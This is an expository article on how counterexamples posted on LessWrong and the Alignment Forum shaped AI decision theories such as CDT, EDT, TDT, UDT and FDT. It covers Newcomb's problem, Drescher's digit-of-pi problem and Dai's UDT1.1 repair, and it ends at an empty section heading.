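# How counterexamples on research forums have shaped decision theory for AI

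## Decision theories for programs and the forums where they were debated

A decision theory is a rule for determining what an agent ought to do, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers and economists have worked on such rules for about a century. Since 2009, people concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) have developed their own branch of the subject, much of it in public posts and comments on three linked websites: LessWrong, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and the Alignment Forum. Usually, someone there proposes a theory, someone else invents a small problem on which it gives a wrong or ruinous answer, and the proposer repairs the theory, withdraws it, or argues that the answer was right.

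Nearly all the theories in this debate start from expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected value when doing the act is itself counted as evidence about the outcome. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but they can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

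### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind, and otherwise left B empty. The predictor has already gone, and the agent can now take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

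| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about whether B is full. If it takes only B, the probability that B is full is 99%, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, that probability is 1%, and the expected payoff is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. So it one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

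A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can alter what is in box B. If it assigns probability p to B being full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This holds whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent will leave with $1,000.

Causal theorists know that their agents end up poorer, but they answer that the predictor is paying people to be irrational. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates their argument by saying that a superintelligence could just as well pay everyone who believes that the sky is green.

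Defenders of causal decision theory also have a counterexample to evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose that a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. In Yudkowsky's figures, 89% of gene carriers who chew gum die of an abscess, against 99% of carriers who do not. Among people without the gene, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore lowers the risk for both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent abstains and gives up the protection. Philosophers have more often told this story about smoking. Yudkowsky changed it because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to let common-sense conclusions override the logic of a puzzle. Some defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who already feels the urge to chew learns nothing more from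 chewing. Its proponents believe that the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Nozick had asked one-boxers to explain how the two cases differ. Allan Gibbard and William Harper held in 1978 that they have the same structure. If so, a consistent agent must either take one box and abstain from gum or take two boxes and chew. Yudkowsky replied by considering what a CDT agent would do if it could bind itself well in advance. It would bind itself to one-box before the predictor looks, because doing so causes her to fill the box. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, because a commitment can't change its genes. If an agent that cares only about causes treats the cases differently, they must differ, and a theory could consistently recommend taking one box and chewing the gum.

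A harder version, from Gary Drescher's 2006 work, makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills B if she foresaw that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. A CDT agent that sees both boxes full takes both. So does an EDT agent, because it can already see what B contains and its choice gives no further evidence about that. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people agree with this choice. Yet an agent disposed to take both will nearly always find B empty. With a 99% predictor, its expected payoff before it looks is again $11,000, while an agent disposed to take only B can expect about $990,000.

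### Theories for an agent that is a program

Anyone who has a computer program's source code can copy it, read it, or run it in advance on the input it is about to receive, so prediction this accurate is more plausible for a program than for a person. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) contrast two pictures of an agent. In the familiar one, the agent acts on its environment from outside, as a player acts on a video game. In the other, which fits a real machine, the agent is part of the environment, which may be large enough to hold other copies of it.

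CDT agents can do badly when paired with copies of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two agents in separate rooms who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Each CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect in the other room and that defecting gains it $1,000 whatever the other agent does, so both defect. If the agents are deterministic programs with the same input, the outcomes in which only one defects cannot occur.

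A philosopher can ask which act is rational for someone facing Newcomb's boxes, but a programmer has to choose the procedure that produces the act. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT or EDT agent able to rewrite its own code would choose to imitate a different theory on a large class of problems. A designer who installed CDT could not then count on such an agent to keep running it.

That different theory is Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation or anything that depends on it occurs. An accurate predictor's model of the agent depends on that computation, so the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent also chews the gum, because the gene doesn't depend on the computation.

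Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, set out what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and an input X, and to work out what follows if S returns one output rather than another on that input. A UDT agent does what is best judged from its prior, without conditioning on what it has observed. Dai's example is "counterfactual mugging", in which Omega, the forums' usual name for a highly reliable and truthful predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100; if it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's program the agent starts with $100. If the prediction is perfect, a policy of paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average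 of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that conditions on the coin having landed heads refuses, because it can then only lose money by paying, whereas a UDT agent pays because paying has the higher average when judged from its prior.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to TDT. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results, taking into account how everything that depends on that output would change, including accurate predictions of it. It one-boxes even when it can see that both boxes are full. In the version its inventors prefer, the agent compares policies, which are complete rules for what to do on each observation it might make.

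Yudkowsky and Soares write all three of CDT, EDT and FDT as ways of maximising one quantity:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the value of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The theories differ over how to construct that scenario. An EDT agent uses the ordinary conditional probability of o given x and a. In the scenario a CDT agent constructs, it changes only its act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent changes the output of its decision function.

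That last step raises a problem that recurs in much of the later debate. A fixed function has one output on a given input, so supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. A statement about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody had a satisfactory general account of how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they regard it as a technical gap and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

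### The forums and their rules

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in 2009, after three years on the group blog Overcoming Bias. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then known as the Singularity Institute, which published his TDT report and supported the work on FDT. *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) records that activity on the site declined steadily in 2015 and 2016, and that a new team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017.

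Anyone can open an account there and post on almost any subject. A moderator reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. Since the change described in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), the site has also displayed what moderators reject, usually with a reason. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), authors must put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into labelled blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on a detector of machine-written text. Authors can post an argument that a model helped them find, including a counterexample, without a label if they write it up in their own words.

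Readers vote on posts and comments. The *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) says an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", which is different from "this is correct". In 2022 the site added a separate agreement vote, on comments only, as an experiment. Users collect points, called karma, which give their votes more weight. According to *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A score therefore reflects interest, weighted toward established users, and a post can score well for an instructive mistake. Users with enough karma (50 for a post on their personal blog, 2,000 for one on the front page) may delete comments under their own posts and ban people from commenting there. A banned critic can still write a separate post.

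LessWrong's breadth became a nuisance for technical work. *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) explains that academics whom MIRI sent to read the decision theory posts wondered why the same site discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Some of the discussion took place elsewhere, in a closed email group on decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) notes that many early users of the new forum came from that group. Its arguments left no public record, so an idea may be older than the post that presents it, and some errors will have been caught privately.

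MIRI built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to hold these conversations in the open. In the first post, *Welcome!* (2014), Benja Fallenstein explained that anyone could read the forum but posting was by invitation. Fallenstein wanted a forum as well as technical reports because several results were waiting to be written up. The mathematics was not hard to write up, but a standalone report also had to motivate the problem and supply all the background, which the forum's readers already had. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch in March 2015 and listed early posts, including Soares's "Why conditioning on 'the agent takes action a' isn't enough". Outsiders could now submit links to work they had published elsewhere. A link became visible to the public after two members liked it, and good original work could earn its author an invitation.

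Commenters argued about the forum's scope on the day it was announced. LaVictoire's draft rules excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically. One LessWrong commenter warned that this might encourage "cargo cult formalization", meaning mathematics for show, and LaVictoire narrowed the exclusion to "non-technical philosophizing". Another commenter objected to the exclusion of general advances in machine learning, which was softened but kept, and declined to take part.

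The Alignment Forum replaced this site in 2018. Its founders wanted to keep a small group of experts while letting outsiders take part, a balance that most scientific fields have to strike, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) explains that every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, while only members can comment on the Alignment Forum itself. By 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, according to its own FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021). Members can post without review and can promote other people's work from LessWrong. Everyone else submits work for approval, which may take a few days. Some people have complained about how members are selected. In reply to one complaint, under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a person who helped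 set up the forum recalled that almost no researchers had wanted to join an open one.

The FAQ also explains why the founders preferred a forum to a journal. It lists immediate publication, easy linking, and "distributed rating of quality", which it glosses as "peer review". That comparison is generous, because a journal's referee has to read the paper and give reasons before publication, while a forum voter doesn't have to do either. There is some evidence on how well each method finds errors.

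The technical reports fall somewhere between the two. The institute published the TDT report itself in 2010, after people had been arguing about the theory for some time. Dai began the 2009 post by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. A commenter complained that the thread was full of references to an unpublished theory and asked what people who used the name thought they were talking about. It was a fair question, since a theory that exists only in scattered remarks has no fixed version to criticize.

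Correction on these sites depends mostly on authors, who can edit a post, add a note to it, write a new post, or mark the old one as superseded, which is the closest the forums come to a retraction. For comments, the loose convention is to leave the original words in place and add a retraction, so that the replies still make sense. Dai's 2009 post shows how uneven the result can be. A follow-up with "Fixing a Bug in UDT1" in its title appeared in February 2010, but the note at the foot of the original gives the theory's later name and points to a wiki entry without mentioning a bug. GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the site, does show the fix beneath the original, tenth in a long list of later posts and comments that link to it, sorted by score. Someone who follows a link to the 2009 post and reads only the argument will learn the faulty version.

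### What a counterexample can do

In mathematics a single counterexample finishes a general claim. In decision theory it depends on what the claim was.

Some claims are formal, so the mathematical standard applies to them. Suppose a program searches for proofs about the consequences of each possible act, and takes an act once it has proved that act to be the better one. If it is offered a $5 bill or a $10 bill, it should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant present a proof that one such program, given enough time to search, always takes the $5. A defender can look for a gap in the proof, but if there is none, the claim that the program chooses well is false, regardless of anyone's intuitions about rationality.

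Other counterexamples show that a definition can be mathematically consistent and still fail to serve its purpose. EDT evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on that act, which are undefined if the act has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore stipulate that the agent does not consider such acts. As a result, an EDT agent already certain that it will two-box never evaluates one-boxing, even though a theory of choice is supposed to compare the options. An obvious repair is to require the agent to give every act some small probability, for instance because a cosmic ray might strike its circuits. Demski and Garrabrant respond with the example of an agent that always takes the left-hand path because it would go right only if its hardware had failed, in which case it could expect many other things to go wrong. The probabilities are now all well defined, but the agent still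 has no sensible estimate of what the right-hand path is like. Objections of this kind are persuasive only to the extent that people agree on what the definition was for.

The remaining counterexamples rest on a judgement about what a rational agent would do, and a defender can reject that judgement. In the transparent-boxes case, FDT requires the agent to leave $1,000 in plain sight beside a million that is already there, and many people take that as reason enough to discard the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept what FDT requires and argue that the intuition against it is unreliable. They compare the case with one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds a stranger dying in the desert. The driver will give the stranger a lift only in return for a true promise of $1,000 on arrival. Once safe in the city, the stranger gains nothing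 further by paying. In both cases, a predictor confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 only on those who will later give up $1,000 for no further gain, yet many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told deserve little trust. Their argument shows that the two judgements are hard to reconcile, but not which one to give up, and a committed causal theorist can keep the money in both cases.

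Academic decision theory also develops through counterexamples. Yudkowsky's report describes two camps that present each other with paradoxes, each citing cases in which its own agents do better. It also cites Andy Egan, who in 2007 set out what he saw as fatal problems for both CDT and EDT and hoped that some other formal theory would succeed. These exchanges have not produced agreement. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, forty years after Nozick's paper, 31% favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% chose "other".

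## Drescher's digit-of-pi problem for timeless decision theory

An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) has to know what depends on its own computation. This is fairly obvious in Newcomb's problem, but a general theory needs a definition of this dependence. Gary Drescher, the computer scientist who devised the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, asked Yudkowsky for one by email. He posted a counterexample to Yudkowsky's answer in "A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)" on LessWrong in February 2010.

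### Why TDT needs a notion of dependence

The two had argued about a related puzzle the year before, in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) and the comments beneath it. Drescher described an agent with numbered options, where option 6 is worth 6, option 7 is worth 7, and so on. After evaluating option 7 correctly, the agent considers option 6. It reasons that it always picks the best option and already knows of one worth 7, so if it picks option 6, that option must be worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but option 6 is worth 6. An agent can therefore misjudge the value of an act if it evaluates the act by asking what it could infer from having chosen it.

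Yudkowsky took his remedy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if a variable had a different value, Pearl removes the arrows leading into it, sets its value by hand, and recalculates only the variables downstream. A TDT agent does this to the output of its own computation. It leaves everything upstream unchanged, including the values that led to the choice, so it never concludes that option 6 must have been better than it looked.

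Causal graphs don't normally include computations, and Yudkowsky argued that they should, using an example about calculators. A factory builds two calculators, sets both to work out 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone who has inspected both machines completely, but hasn't done the multiplication, will still expect them to show the same number. By the usual rules for causal graphs, that person's remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be independent, because neither display affects the other and every common physical cause is already known. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the unknown answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow to each calculator. An agent's act and an accurate prediction of it likewise both have the output of the agent's computation as a parent.

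The calculator example is a good reason to include such nodes, but it doesn't determine which arrows to draw between computations. Yudkowsky admitted that finding an unknown causal network is extremely difficult even without logical uncertainty, and he invited readers to offer a different graph that fitted the same facts. Drescher replied that TDT was more promising than any other decision theory he knew, including his own. He explained that he had meant his example to show that anyone who reasons about what would have happened must specify what to hold fixed.

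### The predictor and the digit

Yudkowsky's emailed definition says that a computation D depends on a computation C if, given one's current, incomplete knowledge of logic, supposing that C has a particular output lets one infer something new about D's output. In the neatest case, each possible output of C determines D's output exactly. The definition gives the right result for Newcomb's predictor, because if the agent's computation is supposed to output "one box", it follows that an accurate simulation of it does too.

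Drescher wrote back with a problem, and Yudkowsky suggested that he post it. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor has two modules:

- D is an infallible simulation, which outputs "true" if the agent will take only the large box. An edit to the post specifies that D predicts what the agent will do *if it sees the million*.
- E outputs "true" if a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random from ridiculously large numbers and tells the agent which position it is. The agent can't compute a digit that far out, so it gives E a probability of 0.1.

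The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of D and E is true, a condition called "exclusive or" (XOR). The agent knows all of this.

| What the agent does on seeing the million (D) | The digit of pi (E) | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | Not zero | Full |
| Takes only the large box | Zero | Empty |
| Takes both boxes | Not zero | Empty |
| Takes both boxes | Zero | Full |

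The edit makes clear what D predicts when the box turns out to be empty, so each row of the table has a definite result.

If the agent looks and sees the million, only the rows with a full box remain possible. If its computation C outputs "one box", D is true, so E must be false and the digit is not zero. If C outputs "two boxes", D is false, so E must be true and the digit is zero. The output of C fully determines E, so E depends on C under Yudkowsky's definition.

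Under TDT, the agent should then choose as if it controlled the digit. Drescher imagined an agent that wants the digit to be zero, perhaps because it has a large bet on it. If its preference is strong enough, it would take both boxes for the sake of the bet, although nobody's choice of boxes influences pi.

Two fair coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that exactly one landed heads can infer either result from the other. Turning one coin over would still not change the other. Seeing the million connects the agent's choice to the digit in the same way. Yudkowsky's definition goes wrong because it counts any inference the agent can draw from its current knowledge, which now includes an observation that depended on both the choice and the digit.

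In *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, a variant of Drescher's problem, the mistake costs the agent money even if it has no interest in pi. A friend called Alpha has tossed a coin, or looked up whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in an envelope for the agent. Omega then offers the agent a £10 note and says it predicted that the agent would refuse the note if and only if the envelope contains the million. Refusing implies that the envelope is full, so an agent using the emailed definition refuses. But Alpha has already filled the envelope or left it empty, and will deliver it whatever Omega does, so the agent loses £10 by refusing and gains nothing.

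### Yudkowsky's repairs and Drescher's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that the agent should not treat the digit as something it could choose, and saw two ways to get that result. TDT could use a causal graph of mathematical facts, in which the XOR of D and E lies downstream of both. Or TDT could treat facts the agent learned by observation separately from facts it derived mathematically, so that the agent could no longer draw conclusions about pi from seeing the million.

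Arithmetic doesn't determine the arrows in a graph of mathematical facts. Suppose that D is true, E is false and the box is full. If D were false instead, it would be consistent for E to stay false and the box to be empty, or for the box to stay full and E to become true. TDT needs the first outcome, but the XOR relation is symmetrical and fits both equally well. The fact that mathematics can't change doesn't justify holding the digit fixed, because D's output is as much a mathematical fact as the digit is.

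Yudkowsky then tried a rule that relied more on physics. Once a physical process has finished running a computation, the agent should draw a causal boundary around it and treat the result as an event with effects. The predictor's machine finishes computing D and E, and the two results together cause the box to be full or empty. If the agent intervenes on its own output, D's result and the contents of the box change, but E's result does not.

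He conceded that this looked ad hoc, but it also dealt with a problem he had not set out to solve. Suppose Omega reports that an agent and a stranger will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. The stranger may be just a piece of paper with a move written on it, and Omega may only have checked that the two moves match. Under the emailed definition, the stranger's move depends on the agent's, so the agent cooperates to secure cooperation in return, although its choice does not affect what is written on the paper. With a boundary around each finished computation, Omega's report is an effect of two separate moves and gives the agent no control over the stranger's move.

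Drescher objected that the rule assumes the notion it is supposed to define, and he seems to be right. The boundary makes the agent treat D's result and E's result as separate events, but the agent must still decide that D's result changes with its own output and that E's doesn't. This is easy to decide for an exact copy of the agent's program. But a predictor might use a quite different program that reaches the same answer, or a rough psychological model of the agent, and then the agent must already know which computations depend on its own.

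Yudkowsky's later TDT report didn't fill the gap. It gives provably equivalent computations a single node, which covers exact copies and differently built calculators doing the same sum. This rule would also keep the digit of pi separate from the agent's choice, since no proof connects them without the observation. But it doesn't cover a predictor that is right 99% of the time, because such a predictor isn't provably equivalent to the agent. The report describes Bayesian networks, the probabilistic diagrams the theory relies on, as poorly suited to mathematical proof, and leaves a formal algorithm for later.

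Participants worked out much of this as they wrote. One participant in the 2010 thread later marked one of their own comments as wrong. In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky described his post as a hurried comment that had grown too long, and Drescher called his own rival theory "hastily specified". Dai questioned whether a decision theory needed causal graphs at all and admitted that he hadn't got far in Pearl's book. After reading one of Pearl's papers, he reported that Yudkowsky's answer now made much more sense, except for one part. A journal article would have left all of this out. Readers of the threads can see which repairs were tried and why the participants were unhappy with them, but have to work out which statements people still stood by at the end.

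### Dai's world program

Wei Dai used updateless decision theory (UDT) to answer Drescher. He wrote the scenario as a "world program", a short program that calls the agent's decision algorithm S. The program computes whether the digit is zero and what S returns when shown the million. It fills the large box if exactly one of the two conditions holds, then calls S with what the agent sees and pays out accordingly.

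A UDT agent evaluates each policy by its results across the whole program, without first conditioning on seeing the million. Suppose the small box holds the usual $1,000 and the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. If it takes only the large box on seeing the million, the box is full unless the digit is zero, and the expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. If it takes both, the box is full only when the digit is zero, and the expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The probability that the digit is zero is 0.1 under either policy, so taking both boxes on seeing the million lowers the expected payoff by $799,100 without improving the odds of a bet on pi.

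This resolves Drescher's example, because the inference from the choice to the digit needed the observation as a premise, but it doesn't define dependence. The calls to S are written into the world program, so a reader can see where the agent's choice has effects. A real agent would have to find those places for itself. Later the same year, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, took up this question in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) and tried to explain how an agent can control a program that has no explicit variable for the agent's choice.

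Dai had left such work to a component of UDT called "mathematical intuition", which estimates what follows if S returns a given output. Yudkowsky had already singled out that component in the 2009 discussion, when Dai dealt with the numbered options by replacing S with an instruction to return option 6 and running the program. He thought the component had to invent a causal graph, a step he called "still magic", and then update it by Pearl's rules. He allowed that an agent might not need the graph if it could run all of reality outside itself as a program. But a physical computer exerts a slight gravitational pull on its surroundings that varies with the state of its transistors, and it can't determine all those states before it finishes computing.

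### The same gap in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which replaced TDT in 2017, handles observations better. An FDT agent that sees the million considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output *on the input "the box is full"*, including that it might then have seen an empty box. It doesn't infer anything about pi from seeing the million.

The benefit shows in XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) with much the same structure as Drescher's. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter,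 paying implies that there are no termites, so an evidential decision theory (EDT) agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because its payment would affect whether the letter came but not whether the house has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares get this answer from a graph on which the termites are not downstream of the decision. Ordinary causal knowledge justifies drawing the graph that way, but there is no comparable method for a digit of pi. They would have liked an operator, which they call "true", that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true, but they write that it is "not clear how to define" one. Instead, they require someone to supply the graph of logical dependencies, just as causal decision theory (CDT) requires a causal graph. FDT handles Drescher's problem correctly if the graph has no arrow from the agent's decision to the digit,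 but it would make TDT's mistake if given the arrows that the emailed definition would have produced.

Pearl had shown how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that doing the same for logical dependence was perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they doubted whether Pearl's framework could accommodate logical dependence at all. Soares and Fallenstein had already considered the possibility that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists. Designers might instead build a system on CDT and have it work out which decision theory they would have wanted. But Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the designers would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and that an agent that starts with a faulty decision theory and rewrites itself won't necessarily arrive at a good one.

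## Two counterexamples to updateless decision theory in 2010

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) correctly handled Drescher's problem about a digit of pi, but two other problems in 2010 revealed faults in UDT. Dai found the first in February, the same month Drescher posted the pi problem, and published it with a repair. Drescher raised the second in April, and nobody has yet found a repair without serious drawbacks.

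### The first version of the theory

Dai now calls the 2009 version UDT1. (Others write UDT 1.0.) It represents the world as a set of programs, some of which call the agent's decision algorithm S. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, lists what a designer has to supply:

- the inputs X that the agent might receive and the outputs Y that it might return;
- the world programs, with the histories that each might produce when it runs;
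- a utility function U, which gives a value to every combination E of those histories;
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X.

When the agent receives X, it calculates this sum for every possible output Y and returns the output with the highest result:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E

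The input only tells the agent which calls to S it is answering, and doesn't eliminate any of the world programs. The forums' wiki article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT1 as a small change to evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent maximises expected utility conditional on its act and its observations, while a UDT1 agent conditions only on its act.

Counterfactual mugging, which Nesov posted in March 2009, shows why anyone would want to drop updates. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote it as a program with two branches. In the heads branch, Omega asks for $100, and the program calls S, the agent's program, with the input "heads". In the tails branch, Omega may pay out $10,000. This branch never calls S with "heads", but it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return, so the agent's answer can affect both branches. Its effect on the tails branch depends on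 Omega's accuracy. If Omega is right with probability q whatever the agent would do, paying raises the chance of the $10,000 from 1 − q to q. The two branches are equally likely, so paying is better if 10,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 100, or q is above 50.5%.

An agent that ignores evidence would be useless, and Dai used a second example to show that UDT1 responds to evidence. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As each ball is drawn, the agent must give the probability that it is red. The best rule over all possible orders is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left. An agent following that rule answers 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, the same as if it had updated its beliefs in the ordinary way.

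*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) combines the two examples. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. The stakes are $10 and $100. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and rewards it according to its overall chance of paying, the agent should disregard the tosses and pay, because the coin is fair on average. A UDT agent therefore takes the evidence into account when Omega's prediction does too.

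### Two copies with different numbers

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai had often explained it as if it chose the best rule for all inputs and then followed that rule. He had assumed that the two procedures would produce the same behaviour, because a UDT1 agent takes account of the logical links between its own instances. In February 2010 he posted a game in which they might produce different behaviour.

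Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and, without communicating with the other, chooses option A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what S(2) would be if S(1) were A. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, it must conclude the same about B, because nothing in the game distinguishes the two options. The copies then always match and win nothing. If it concludes instead that copy 2 would choose B, it must also expect copy 2 to choose A whenever copy 1 chooses B. Both options appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way about its own input and also takes A, so they win nothing. Neither assumption gives the right result.

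Dai's repaired theory, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares complete input-output maps:

| f(1) | f(2) | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, between the last two rows. But the copies run the same comparison on the same list, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 looks up f(1) and takes A, while copy 2 looks up f(2) and takes B. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a map f in place of X and Y, and the agent finds the map f* that maximises

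EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E

before returning f*(X). Since X plays no part in the sum, the agent can do this calculation once and reuse the answer for every input.

Some readers replied to the post by explaining how they would win the game. Dai answered that winning was easy, and that the hard part was designing an algorithm that would solve this problem along with every other it might face. Another commenter defended UDT1 by arguing that its designer could choose a mathematical intuition that happened to make copy 1 take A and copy 2 take B. A critic called that cheating, because the designer would have to find the winning strategy first and then build it in. The defence is formally correct, since UDT1 places almost no restrictions on the mathematical intuition, but for the same reason it gives UDT1 little support.

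Some people had hoped that agents would reach fair and efficient bargains just by considering how their decisions were logically linked. Dai concluded that if this was not enough for an agent to cooperate with its own copy, it was unlikely to be enough for agents with different goals.

### Inputs or equilibria

Dai's game depends on a tie, but UDT1 can also fail without one, so a better way of breaking ties would not be enough to fix it. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and is then offered the same choice and told that this is its second attempt. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it gives probability q to pressing red on the other attempt, whatever it does now. Red is then worth $5q and green $10(1 − q), so red looks better if q is above 2/3. A UDT1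 agent whose prior makes it that pessimistic about itself will press red twice. If the agent could not tell the two attempts apart, both would have the same input, and UDT1 would press green.

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. If each attempt counts as a player, pressing red twice and pressing green twice are both equilibria of this game, so UDT1.1 could be seen as a method for selecting the best equilibrium. Two participants in a later LessWrong thread disagreed about whether that was the point of Dai's repair, and one of them offered two games to show that it was not.

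In the first, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. If both press 1, each wins $100. If both press 2, each wins $200. Otherwise they win nothing. Both winning outcomes are equilibria, but UDT1 can pick the better one. Alice and Bob have the same input, so an agent running UDT1 in both rooms only has to compare "everyone with this input presses 1" with "everyone with this input presses 2".

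In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to obey. Yet a version of UDT1 that acts on proofs can fail. A player told to press button 1 would look for a proof that if everyone who receives that instruction obeys, the payoff will be $500. There may be no such proof, because the payoff also depends on what a player with a different instruction does. UDT1.1 considers the map "press whichever button you are told to" and can prove that it yields $500.

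The other participant was puzzled by this, since an agent should obey unless it believes that obeying makes its partner disobey. Even that belief would rarely matter. Let a be the probability that the partner obeys if the agent obeys, and b the probability that the partner obeys if the agent doesn't. Obeying is worth $100 + $400a, and disobeying is worth $100b, which is at most $100. An agent that reasons with probabilities will therefore obey unless a is 0 and b is 1, in which case it is indifferent.

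The participants had different kinds of agent in mind. For an agent that acts on proofs, UDT1.1 fixes how UDT1 handles inputs, as the person who devised the two games maintained. For an agent that acts on probabilities, the second game is hardly a counterexample to UDT1. The problem with the red and green buttons is a counterexample for such an agent, and UDT1.1 helps there by choosing the better equilibrium. Dai's description allowed both readings because he had never specified how the mathematical intuition works.

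### An agent that can simulate its predictor

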